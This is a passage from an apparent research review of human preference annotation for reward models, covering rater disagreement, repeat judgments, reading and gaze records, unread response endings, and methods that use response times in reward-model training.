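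The choice of raters made no difference to the ranking of the six models in MultiPref, because many of the reversals cancelled out. Jha estimates that with ten models, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing place. Reward models learn from individual items, so the choice of raters could still affect them even when the ranking is stable.

Clearer instructions can increase agreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), better instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement among three raters from 0.63 to 0.75. Higher agreement means better votes only if the raters had misunderstood the task before.

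### Why raters disagree

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, such as disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experiences.

Much of the disagreement in the disputes that Zhang and colleagues classified looks like signal rather than noise. Response length played a part in 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and prompts with more than one sensible reading in 20% and 22%. A dispute could have several causes. When three of the researchers classified the same examples separately, their alphas were 0.68 and 0.62, so they often, but not always, identified the same causes.

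Some votes may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found a participant in PRISM who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The paper suggests that this person saw the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other. The Kanye ratings probably contain more information about the rater's values than the "Hello" ratings do.

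### Asking the same rater again

Asking raters to judge the same items twice can help separate stable differences in taste from noise. Suppose 75% of people firmly prefer one response on each item and 25% firmly prefer the other. Two people chosen at random would agree 62.5% of the time, but each person would give the same answer when asked again. If everyone instead made independent mistakes 25% of the time, people would match their own earlier votes only 62.5% of the time.

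In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated comparisons after three days chose the same side in 51 of 75, or 68%. The margin of error is at least ten points, and switching to a tie counted as a change. Each person judged answers to their own questions, so differences in taste between raters can't explain the changes. Repeated comparisons are especially useful for datasets like IFLLM, where only one person judges each response and agreement between raters can't be measured.

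In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose using repeats to assess individual raters. In their model, a rater considers a share η of items carefully and chooses at random on the rest. On three of the four datasets they examined, checking a rater against an expert would take 100 to 500 items, because careful people also disagree about close pairs.

When a rater judges the same item twice, the two votes match with probability 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where η is the share of items the rater considers carefully and δ is the share of those items on which the second vote is still effectively a guess. If δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful repeats 95% of votes, and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86%.

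The method assumes that δ is small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives reason to doubt this, since people changed many of their votes, especially the "slightly better" ones. A careful rater who happened to get many close pairs could therefore look careless, and someone who always picked the longer response would look perfect.

Even under the model's assumptions, distinguishing 95% from 86% takes roughly 100 repeats per person. Raters in PreferRead judged only ten items each, so repeats could measure the consistency of the group but not of individuals. Two repeats from each of 300 people would estimate the average to within about four percentage points. Some raters should repeat their items days later, because within one session they may remember their votes.

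Showing raters the same comparison twice also misses differences in how they understand the question. As *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out, one person may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", and each would still answer consistently.

Removing inconsistent raters can also shift the results in one direction. The same paper found that removing them from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent raters tended to rate prompts as less harmful. The scale may partly explain this tendency, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

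### Known answers and rater accuracy

Items with known answers measure attention more directly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a number for each rater's care, from 0 for random choices to 1 for ideal ones. If this number multiplies the difference between two responses' scores, a fully careful rater picks the better response 88% of the time when the scores differ by 2, and a half-careful rater does so 73% of the time. When the scores differ by 0.2, the figures are 55% and 52.5%, so close pairs barely distinguish careful raters from careless ones. Test items therefore need obvious answers, so they can't measure how well someone judges difficult pairs.

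The Dawid-Skene model, from 1979, estimates raters' accuracy without known answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation, which usually starts from the majority votes:

1. Estimate the probability that each label is correct for each item.
2. Compare each rater's votes with these estimates to work out how often the rater mistakes A for B and B for A.
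3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time votes for A, and two who are right 60% of the time vote for B. The first vote puts the odds in favour of A at 9 to 1, and each vote for B divides them by 1.5, leaving 4 to 1. The model therefore gives A an 80% chance of being correct, although B won the vote.

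A related model, GLAD, also estimates how easy each item is. It gives a rater's chance of being right as 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × ease)). When ease is close to zero, even an able rater is right only about half the time, so GLAD can represent items on which raters are effectively guessing.

These models work well when a correct label exists. In simulations with three, five or seven votes per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid-Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting did. The advantage fell to about three points when none of the simulated raters deliberately gave wrong answers.

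Dawid-Skene suits preferences less well. If seven of ten raters like detailed responses and three like brief ones, the model will tend to treat the three as inaccurate and give their votes less weight. Ten items per person are also too few to estimate each rater's accuracy well. The model is better suited to separate factual questions, such as whether a response contains an error, with many items per rater.

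### Keeping the votes

A majority label records 3–0 and 2–1 votes as the same win. A reward model could instead train on the share of votes. For a 2–1 vote, the training error is then lowest when the model gives the winner a probability of two thirds, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.69. With the majority label, the error keeps falling as the score difference grows.

Three votes are only a rough guide to what a larger group would prefer. If people are evenly divided on each item, the votes will be unanimous on a quarter of items by chance. If 75% of people prefer one response, the votes will still split 2–1 on 56% of items. The share of votes is therefore more useful across many similar items than for any single item.

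Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. These models were better than standard reward models at telling items that raters disputed from items they agreed on, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

That research needed individual votes, but the original release of HelpSteer2 contained only combined scores, so Zhang and colleagues had to work with its creators to publish the votes separately. A new dataset should include every rater's individual votes, even if it also provides a majority label. It should also give a confidence interval for its agreement statistic, as James (2026) recommends in *Counting on Consensus*. In the ten-item example, the 95% interval for alpha runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.8, so the estimate of 0.36 is compatible with anything from guessing to strong agreement.

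## What reading records show about how raters decide

Two raters may disagree because they want different things, find the choice close, or have read different parts of the text. The cursor log in PreferRead offers some evidence about which reason applies, because it covers nearly 3,000 trials, each with one rater judging one item.

### Going back before the vote

Raters returned to at least one section in 54% of trials. They re-read the response they later chose in 38.4% of trials, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected response in 25.4%. They went back to the prompt about as often as to the rejected response, although de Langis and colleagues say in their abstract that raters rarely revisited the prompt. Raters who re-read the prompt may have been checking what the person had asked. In one item, about how many egg yolks to eat a day, the prompt included an earlier exchange with an assistant,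 and the rater spent more time on the person's questions than on the assistant's long reply.

Raters re-read something in 54% of trials, and in 74% of those they visited their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before voting, which is probably true of many of these visits but not all. Raters re-read something and visited the chosen response last in 40% of all trials, but they re-read the chosen response in only 38.4%, so some of the last visits must have been first visits. For example, a rater could read the rejected response, go back to the prompt, and then read the response they would choose. A pause on the way to the vote button could also be logged as a last visit.

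Research on gaze suggests another explanation. *Reading Decisions from Gaze Direction during Graphics Turing Test of Gait Animation* (2025) describes an experiment by Shimojo and colleagues in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. People looked more at the face they eventually chose, especially when the two were similarly attractive, a pattern known as the gaze cascade. Shimojo and colleagues proposed that looking at a face helps form the preference as well as following from it.

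*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern for AI-generated images. In 1,800 trials, 30 people chose between two images, and their gaze shifted towards the chosen one about a second before they answered, whether they felt sure or unsure. If people do something similar with text, the last visit to a response could be part of making the choice. But people can take in an image at a glance, while an average PreferRead response takes more than half a minute to read. A shift in the last second would explain a brief final visit better than it would explain a long re-reading.

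PreferRead's re-reading rates are also hard to reconcile with its path lengths. A rater who visits all three sections makes at least two moves, and each section they re-read adds at least one more. The three rates add up to 0.9 re-read sections per trial, so the average path should have at least 2.9 moves, but the reported average is 2.47, with a standard deviation of 0.97. Either raters often spent less than a second in one of the sections, or the team counted moves and returns differently. The comparison between chosen and rejected responses should still hold, but the exact rates are less certain.

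Few raters re-read in all ten of their trials or in none, but this would happen even if all raters had identical habits. If each rater had a 54% chance of re-reading in every trial, only about one in 400 would do either. De Langis and colleagues conclude that raters have different habits. That is plausible, but to demonstrate it, the number of trials with re-reading would have to vary between raters by more than the standard deviation of about 1.6 trials that chance predicts.

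### Why re-reading and looping point in opposite directions

Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while looping between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. These findings seem contradictory, because looping involves re-reading.

The paths suggest why both can be true. One rater reads the prompt, A and B, then goes back to A and votes for it (prompt–A–B–A). This rater may have been fairly sure already and wanted to confirm a detail. Another goes prompt–A–B–A–B–A before voting. Each return to the other response suggests that the last look did not settle which one to choose. Similarly, people in the image study revisited the image they chose more than the other one, but switched between the images more often per second when they had little confidence in their choice.

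Raters looped in 17.7% of trials, about a third of the trials with re-reading. This low figure suggests that the team used the stricter of the paper's two definitions of a loop, which requires going back and forth at least twice. If a single A–B–A had counted as a loop, raters who re-read their chosen response would have had to return to it via the prompt more than half the time. Under the stricter definition, most quick checks count as re-reading but not as looping.

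De Langis and colleagues report test statistics (chi-squared values of 11.25 for re-reading and 9.42 for looping) but no agreement rates. The rates can be estimated by assuming about 3,000 pairs of raters, overall agreement of 62.5%, and that every loop also counts as re-reading:

| What the rater did | Share of trials | Estimated agreement with another rater |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read nothing | 46% | 59% |
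| Re-read without looping | 36% | 69% |
| Looped | 18% | 57% |

If the tests instead counted each member of a pair separately, giving 6,000 observations, the estimates would be 60%, 67% and 58%. With either count, the group that re-read without looping agreed most. That group is also larger than the group that looped, so it raises the average for re-reading as a whole.

These differences are too small to be much use in judging an individual vote. A rater who looped would disagree with another rater about 43% of the time, compared with 36% for everyone else. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging people who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure. That seems a reasonable way to choose items for extra votes, but it would do little to clean the data, because removing every vote with a loop would discard 18% of the dataset and raise agreement from 62.5% to only about 64%.

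### How strong is the evidence?

Raters who disagreed had slightly longer paths, averaging 2.56 moves compared with 2.42 for those who agreed. The difference is about 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen rater who disagreed would have a longer path than a randomly chosen rater who agreed about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The difference adds up to about six seconds over two average responses. Judging from the test result, it is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Slow reading has many causes, including using a trackpad, so a slow rater is not necessarily unsure. De Langis and colleagues propose flagging unusually fast reading as possible carelessness. That may work for extreme cases, but within the normal range, faster readers agreed slightly more.

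Word coverage was almost the same in both groups, and de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm vote quality. However, two raters who both stop reading before they reach a serious error can still agree with each other.

The statistical tests also treat the observations as more independent than they are. Three raters form three pairs on each item, so each reading record appears in two pairs. After a 2–1 vote, each rater in the majority belongs to one pair that agrees and one that disagrees. That rater's record therefore counts in both groups, which makes the groups more alike. Each person also contributes ten trials, and someone who is slow on one item is likely to be slow on the next.

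Ignoring these connections usually makes p-values too small. If the repeated records contained only half as much information as the tests assume, the p-value for path length would rise from 0.001 to about 0.02, and the one for reading speed from 0.006 to about 0.05. Neither would remain significant after the team's correction for multiple comparisons. A better analysis would use a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between raters and between items, and anyone can run one because the data are public.

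Even a solid association would not show that looping causes disagreement or that re-reading prevents it. The most obvious alternative is that the item affects both, since a close pair should produce longer paths and more split votes. De Langis and colleagues found no relationship between re-reading and how similar the two responses were in meaning. But they measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, which mainly compares what texts are about. It would probably rate "aspirin is safe for cats" and "aspirin is unsafe for cats" as very similar, though the choice between them is easy for anyone who knows the answer. Close decisions could therefore still lead to more re-reading.

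To test whether rereading improves votes, a project could ask a random half of its raters to reread both responses before voting. If those raters agreed with each other more often than the other half did, or caught more planted errors, rereading would be the likely reason.

### Do people spend longer on the response they prefer?

PreferRead's raters went back to their chosen response more often, and Chang and colleagues say that users tend to spend more time on the response they like. But Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent more time per word on rejected responses. Differences in what the studies measured and how they defined "preferred" explain most of this conflict.

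For OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded how 24 people in a laboratory read responses to 360 prompts from OASST1, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. For each prompt, the team used the two responses furthest apart in the ranking. Participants read the prompt, read each response on its own screen, and then chose between them. Three people worked on each set of 45 prompts and could skip up to 15 they felt unqualified to judge. The responses averaged only 58 words, and readers' eyes skipped about half of the words.

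Rejected responses had longer total reading times per word, longer first fixations and more fixations per word than chosen ones. The differences were about 0.2 standard deviations, so the rejected response took longer to read per word in roughly 58% of pairs. The team acknowledges that pairs of responses ranked closer together might show less clear effects.

"Rejected" here refers to the original volunteers' ranking, not the reader's own choice. Readers' choices matched that ranking in only 58% of trials, and in 42% in one of the eight groups. When they differed, the reader preferred the response labelled "rejected".

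This makes it unlikely that readers' own preferences produced the difference. Suppose each person spent more time per word on the response they rejected. The labels would match readers' preferences in 58% of trials and contradict them in 42%, so only 16% of the effect would remain after cancellation. For 0.2 standard deviations to remain, the original effect would have to be about 1.25 standard deviations, which is implausibly large. More likely, something about the lower-ranked texts made them slower to read, regardless of which response the reader preferred.

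In the same study, a language model trained on ordinary reading data predicted reading times from the text alone. It also predicted longer times per word for rejected responses, but the difference was smaller than in the raters' reading times (0.12 standard deviations). On the smaller set of responses that the paper labels unanimous, the model's predictions no longer differed clearly between chosen and rejected responses, while the human difference grew slightly to 0.26. Some of the human difference may therefore come from the task of judging.

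Length may also contribute. The preferred responses were much longer, and people often skim the later parts of a long text, which lowers the average number of fixations per word. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report no comparison of the total time spent on each response, so readers may well have spent more time overall on the preferred ones.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026) present the third gaze dataset, GREAT, in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*. They recorded 38 students, all non-native speakers of English, reading pairs of AI-written texts that averaged 65 words. Students read the two texts one after the other in large type, then saw both together while rating their preference on a five-point scale. The gaze measures come only from the earlier reading. After cleaning, 487 pairs remained. Students took about 21 seconds per text, or 330 milliseconds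 per word, close to the speeds in PreferRead.

He and colleagues tested whether several measures could predict how highly a text scored:

| Measure | What they expected in better texts | What they found in better texts | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per pixel (slower eye movement) | Less | More | 6.4% |
| Total fixation time | Less | Less | 1.3% |
| Number of backward eye movements | More | More | 3.3% |

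The result for time per pixel contradicts the hypothesis that people read good texts faster because the writing is more fluent, but the paper presents it as support. People read good texts more slowly, and He and colleagues interpreted this as deeper engagement. Either idea could be right, but reading speed can't test the hypothesis if both faster and slower reading count as support.

The count of backward eye movements is also suspiciously high. About 44% of recorded eye movements went backwards, compared with 10–15% in ordinary reading. Some of the extra ones may be jumps from the end of one line to the start of the next, or errors in the tracker's estimates. Longer texts have more lines, so the count could partly reflect length, which none of the models took into account.

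He and colleagues describe the students' ratings as their main outcome, but, as in OASST-ETC, these models predict scores that didn't come from the readers. They predict the labels that came with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the source of the texts. The students' ratings matched those labels 80% of the time. All the readings came from a pool of only 39 texts, and the models did not allow for the same text appearing many times, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence about texts in general. A separate reward model in the paper does predict the students' own ratings.

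IFLLM also relates each person's reading to their own preference. The 59 workers who passed the quality checks chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked language models at least three questions about each. They saw either one response or two side by side, while a webcam and the browser recorded gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second. The dataset contains 641 tasks with a single response and 695 with a pair.

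Chang and colleagues then trained a model to predict which response each worker preferred. Several measures of reading time were among its most useful inputs, and its predictions favoured the right-hand response more strongly when the worker had read further into it. The effect flattened when workers had read very little or nearly everything. Workers may read further because they already like a response, or they may discover its merits by reading further. How far they read also partly reflects the response's length, since a worker cannot read 900 characters into a 500-character response.

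### Time per word, total time and distance read

These results can all be true of the same person. Suppose a rater compares a clear response of 100 words with a clumsy one of 60 words, and chooses the clear one:

| Measure | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Words read | 90 of 100 | 45 of 60 |
| Time on each word read | 270 ms | 380 ms |
| Total time | 24.3 seconds | 17.1 seconds |
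| Time divided by all words shown | 243 ms | 285 ms |

The rater spent more time on the chosen response and read more of it, but spent longer on each word of the rejected one. Someone who looked only at total time would conclude that people linger on what they like, and would conclude the opposite from time per word alone.

The average reading times reported in OASST-ETC appear to count only the words that people looked at. Readers made 0.78 fixations per word on average but skipped about half of the words, so each word they looked at received about 1.6 fixations. At roughly a third of a second per fixation, that comes to the reported average of 0.53 seconds. Including the skipped words would roughly halve this average. PreferRead's time per word covers both responses together, so it can't show which response raters read more slowly.

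The display can also affect whether raters spend longer on the response they choose. When responses appear one at a time, as in OASST-ETC and GREAT, raters can't return to the first after seeing the second, so reading time depends mostly on how hard the text is and how thoroughly the rater reads it. When both responses are visible, reading time also includes comparisons, final checks and the gaze cascade, all of which tend to add time to the chosen response.

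In the example, suppose both responses are on the screen and the rater returns to the chosen one for another six seconds. Its total reading time rises to 30.3 seconds, or 303 ms per word shown. This exceeds the 285 ms per word for the rejected response, although the first reading of both texts was the same.

| Source | Display while reading | Whose preference | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Side by side | The rater's own | Raters re-read the chosen response more and skipped less of it |
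| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | One at a time | Original volunteers' | More time per word on rejected responses |
| He and colleagues | One at a time | Original labels | More time per pixel but less total time on better texts |
| Chang and colleagues | Side by side or single | The worker's own | More time on the preferred response, and further reading |

The evidence suggests that people return to the response they are going to choose and read more of it, while weaker texts take slightly longer per word. Nobody has yet shown the same pairs to comparable raters in both layouts. Doing so would separate the effect of the display from differences in texts, readers and labels. Until then, researchers should not treat a long dwell time as a sign of approval unless they know which measure was used and whether the reader could go back.

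### Where people look within a response

IFLLM shows that the length of a response changes how people read it. On average, workers reached the end of short responses quickly and then went back over them. With longer responses they spent more of their time near the beginning and moved down slowly.

Individual records looked much less orderly than the averages. Some workers read steadily to the end, others stopped partway and went back to what they had already seen, and others barely read the response. Ten recordings chosen at random were full of back-and-forth movement and differed sharply from one another. A rule that flags anyone who departs from the average path would therefore flag many people who were reading normally.

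People also seemed to look at different parts of a response depending on its side of the screen. Their gaze concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand response, and near the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines of the left-hand one, around the top middle of the text. Chang and colleagues conclude that layout affects where people look.

Webcam error could explain part of this pattern. The first words of the right-hand response and the end of the first line on the left are both near the middle of the screen. The gaze software uses a regression model, and uncertain estimates from such a model tend to shift towards the average position. That would move the recorded gaze towards the middle from both sides. A laboratory eye tracker would show whether people really begin reading in different places.

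Chang and colleagues also report that people read the left response faster than the right. But their graphs plot position in the text against the share of the session that has passed. If most people start with the left response, they will reach its end earlier in the session even if they read both at the same speed. In PreferRead, a response's position on the left or right made no clear difference to the vote. The test result corresponds to a split of about 50.5% to 49.5%.

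The mouse followed the gaze closely in medium and long responses, which workers had to scroll, but only weakly in short ones. Because scrolling moves new text under both the cursor and the eyes, the two can appear to advance together even when they are on different lines. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the mouse shows how far a worker has got in a long response, but weaker evidence that it shows which sentence they are reading.

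### Unread endings

In PreferRead, raters skipped an average of 21.7 words in rejected responses and 15.6 in chosen ones. The difference is only about six words, but it is statistically much clearer (t = 8.5) than the links with agreement. The skipped words were mostly near the end, especially in rejected responses.

The counts of skipped words do not match the figures for word coverage. Raters covered about 55% of the words in the responses, which would leave around 120 words unread in an average pair, not 37. The 37 may include only words the cursor never touched, while coverage also excludes words it crossed too quickly. If so, the skipped words are good evidence of text that raters never saw.

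De Langis and colleagues infer that people often recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. The skipped words come late in the response, which fits this explanation. But people might also stop because the endings of these responses often contain little of importance, such as the offer of more recipes at the end of the mayonnaise response, or because blurred text makes it more tiring to continue. Early stopping may be less common with current models, whose responses contain fewer obvious faults in the first few lines.

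If raters don't read the ends of responses, training may not penalize serious errors there. This is an inference from how people read and how reward models learn. None of these four studies placed errors at different points in a response to measure the effect on votes, or tested whether models trained on such votes make more mistakes near the end.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose responses A and B are equally good except for a serious error in the last line of A. Raters who see the error choose A 10% of the time, while those who miss it choose A 50% of the time.

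| Raters who reach the error | A's share of votes | Score difference that fits the votes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | −2.20 |
| 60% | 26% | −1.05 |
| 20% | 42% | −0.32 |

When 40% of raters stop too soon, the reward model learns less than half of the full penalty, and when 80% do, it learns about a seventh. More votes from raters who read the same way would make the estimate more precise, but the learned penalty would still be too small.

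Unread endings are probably more dangerous in chosen responses, even though raters skip more words in rejected ones. An error that a rater misses in a chosen response becomes part of a text used in training as the better answer, while a missed error in a rejected response does little harm because the response was rejected anyway. The risk with rejected responses is that raters miss something good near the end, such as a correction or an important warning.

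A project could test whether unread endings distort preference data by placing the same error at the beginning of a response for some raters and at the end for others. There would be direct evidence of distortion if the response lost fewer votes with the error at the end, and the difference came mainly from raters whose cursors never reached the error.

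## Training reward models with reading and timing data

A reward model normally learns from two responses and a vote. Researchers have tried four ways of adding records of behaviour:

- Give more weight to votes that raters cast with confidence, using response time as a sign of confidence.
- Feed the model measures of gaze or mouse movement along with the text.
- Use behaviour to predict the votes of people who never vote, then train on the predictions.
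- Use another model to predict how people would look at a text, and train on this synthetic gaze when nobody has recorded the real thing.

Response time is the cheapest of these records and has the best-developed theory.

### Why strong preferences produce fast votes

Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model. A person comparing responses A and B gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. The evidence starts at 0 and moves up and down at random, but on average it drifts at a rate v, the reward difference between A and B. The person picks A when the evidence reaches +1/2 and B when it reaches −1/2. Two formulas follow:

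P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v))

mean decision time = tanh(v/2) / (2v)

The first is the Bradley-Terry formula, so an ordinary reward model already fits half of the drift-diffusion model. In the second formula, tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When v is 1, the person picks A 73% of the time and takes 0.46/2 = 0.23 units of time on average. When v is 3, the person picks A 95% of the time and takes 0.91/6 = 0.15 units. The units are arbitrary. If they are scaled so that an even choice takes ten seconds, these two choices take about nine and six seconds.

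The table also gives the rough number of votes needed to estimate v with a standard error of 1:

| v | Share choosing A | Mean time | Votes needed without times | Votes needed with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.15 | 22 | 7 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.08 | 405 | 12 |

Response times add no information about the strength of a preference when raters are equally likely to choose either response, but they add a lot when votes are nearly unanimous. Suppose 20 people vote on a pair with v = 3 and 20 on a pair with v = 6. We would expect about 19 votes for A on the first pair and 20 on the second. The first pair would also get a unanimous vote for A 38% of the time, so the votes barely distinguish the two pairs. But the mean response time is 45% shorter for the second pair, and the two averages would typically differ by about 2.6 standard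 errors.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop where customers skip nearly every product. The skips look identical, but a customer who hesitates before skipping probably came closer to buying.

A single time is much less informative. At v = 3, individual times have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.11, so a fast vote can easily come from a weak preference. Most preference datasets have only one to three votes per pair, so a reward model has to combine information from many similar pairs.

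### Adding response times to the training error

If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the two formulas together imply that v equals the average vote divided by twice the average time. At v = 3, the average vote is 0.91 and twice the average time is 0.30.

The obvious way to use this rule is to predict the mean time t for each pair and train the reward model until 2vt matches the votes. Any error in t then causes an error in v. If t is 10% too high, v comes out 9% too low.

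Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, propose a correction. With boundaries at ±1/2, it works like this:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the votes to get a rough reward difference, v₀, for each pair.
2. Estimate the mean time t for each pair, either with a separate model or by putting v₀ into the formula.
3. Train the final reward model to minimise (y − 2(T − t)v₀ − 2vt)², where y is the vote and T is the time it actually took.

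Suppose v₀ is 1, t is 0.23 and the rater picks A. The v that best fits this one vote is 2.7 if the rater took 0.10 units of time and 1.4 if they took 0.40. Without the correction, it would be 2.2 in both cases.

The result is less intuitive when the rater picks B. A fast vote for B gives −1.6 and a slow one gives −2.9, so the fast vote counts less against A. In the drift-diffusion model, speed depends on how strong the preference is, not on which response wins. A fast vote therefore suggests a strong preference, and because the rough model already estimates that people prefer A, the speed partly offsets the vote for B.

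The correction makes the method much less sensitive to mistakes in the first two steps. If v₀ and t are both 10% too high, the final v is less than 1% too high. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

Sawarni and colleagues tested the method only on simulated votes and times. In one experiment, a random neural network supplied the true rewards for 2,000 pairs. Adding times cut the squared error in the estimated rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 when the simulated raters needed little evidence to decide, and from 20.2 to 10.1 when they needed the most. Adding times helped less with choosing the better option. For the raters who needed the most evidence, the reward lost through wrong choices fell by 18%, and the uncorrected method achieved nearly the same reduction.

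Another test used real prompts and pictures from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of AI-generated images. An existing reward model supplied the reward differences, and the drift-diffusion model generated the votes and times. The corrected method again had the lowest error. These results show that the method works when people behave exactly as the drift-diffusion model predicts, but they don't show that real raters behave that way.

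### Ranking votes by speed

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) rely on the weaker assumption that, among comparable votes, faster ones tend to reflect stronger preferences. They do not use a formula to convert seconds into rewards.

If a rater takes 20 seconds over one pair and 45 seconds over another, ResponseRank trains the reward model to give the first pair a larger score difference and to score the chosen response higher in both pairs. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. If the reward model gives the fast vote a difference of 2 and the slow vote a difference of 1, the probability of the desired ranking is 0.49. Swapping the differences lowers the probability to 0.22 and increases the training error. A vote with no comparable partner contributes the ordinary Bradley-Terry error, so a project can mix votes with and without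 times.

In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as an ordinary reward model to reach the same accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, which has four votes on each pair of chatbot responses and records how long raters took, but these times did not help. Raters in MultiPref also had to report the strength of their preference, judge several qualities separately and justify their answers, so the recorded times cover much more than choosing a response.

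Agreement between raters was a better measure of preference strength. Ranking pairs by how many of the four raters agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test, by 3.0 percentage points. It also matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking votes by raters' self-reported preference strength added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Agreement is currently the better-supported measure for projects that can collect several votes per pair.

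Part of ResponseRank's effect may come from the ranking method itself. Even random rankings improved accuracy on new MultiPref pairs compared with the main ordinary model, perhaps by reducing overfitting. Random rankings did not improve the RewardBench 2 score, so the 3.0-point gain there probably reflects information in the raters' agreement.

### Adapting to different people

Response times might also help a model learn the preferences of someone new. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a language model a few examples of a person's choices and have it predict the next one without further training. They prove that a simplified version of the model cannot adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, but can when it also receives response times.

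In a simulation with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, adding timing data raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for people whose preferences differed from those in the training data. For people whose preferences were similar to those in the training data, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%.

Sun and colleagues also used real choices and response times, from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Participants received one food at random from the pair they chose. With 16 choices as examples, accuracy for an unfamiliar group rose from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model also received the times. With four examples, it rose only from 58.1% to 60.5%. This is evidence that real response times carry information about preferences, though people can recognise two snacks far faster than they can read two chatbot responses.

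The theory also requires many votes on each pair from people with the same preferences, because the model divides the average vote by the average time. If a vote for A counts as 1 and two people choose A in 0.1 and 0.4 units of time, the average vote is 1 and the average time is 0.25, which gives 4. Dividing each vote by its own time and then averaging gives 6.25. A dataset with one vote per pair would therefore exaggerate strong preferences.

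A related method in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates the average preference in a mixed population without knowing who cast which vote. Suppose half the raters strongly prefer A, with v = 6, and the other half slightly prefer B, with v = −1. The average is 2.5 in favour of A, but A gets only 63% of the votes, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes estimates a difference of 0.55. Response times can help recover how strongly A's supporters prefer it.

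This method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. A rater who is simply quick would seem to have strong preferences and would count for more in the average. Timing data also cannot be used to decide whether strong preferences should count for more, because that is a choice about fairness.

### Reading takes longer than deciding

The drift-diffusion model describes the time a person spends deciding, but a log measures the time from when the item appears to when the person votes. In preference annotation, most of that time is spent reading. An average PreferRead item takes about 112 seconds to read. If deciding an even choice adds ten seconds, the difference between v = 1 and v = 3 is only about three seconds, which is enough time to read ten words. A slightly longer response or a slower reader could easily hide that difference.

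The methods deal with this problem differently:

| Source | Times used in the tests | Allowance for reading |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* | Simulated with models fitted to real people's choices and times | Subtracts a fixed time for each person |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulated | Subtract an estimate of the time before deciding, which may depend on the text |
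| Kaufmann and colleagues | Simulated, and real times from MultiPref | Compare only votes by the same rater on texts of similar length |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulated, and real times for food choices | None |

Subtracting a fixed time suits pictures or snacks, but not responses that range from one line to several paragraphs. Sawarni and colleagues say that small errors in the subtracted time hardly affect their method, but their formula does not support this. Suppose 0.23 units of reading time remain in every measurement T. The predicted mean t is learned from the same measurements, so it is also 0.23 too high. The two errors cancel in T − t, so the correction does nothing, and the inflated t shrinks the estimated reward difference. A true difference v of 1 is estimated as 0.5, and a v of 3 as 1.2. Longer texts would probably leave larger errors and so shrink the estimates more.

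Comparing votes within groups, as ResponseRank does, is safer. Ranking a rater's votes only against that rater's other votes removes stable differences in reading speed between raters, and grouping pairs by length removes much of the effect of length. But the groups soon become small. PreferRead has ten items per rater, so dividing each rater's items into eight length groups would leave many votes with no other vote to compare with.

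A project could also use a cursor log to start the clock once the rater has read both responses, and so count only the time spent comparing them. These studies did not test this solution. But people also decide while they read. A rater who rejects a response after one line has a strong preference and a short response time, and starting the clock later would discard that information.

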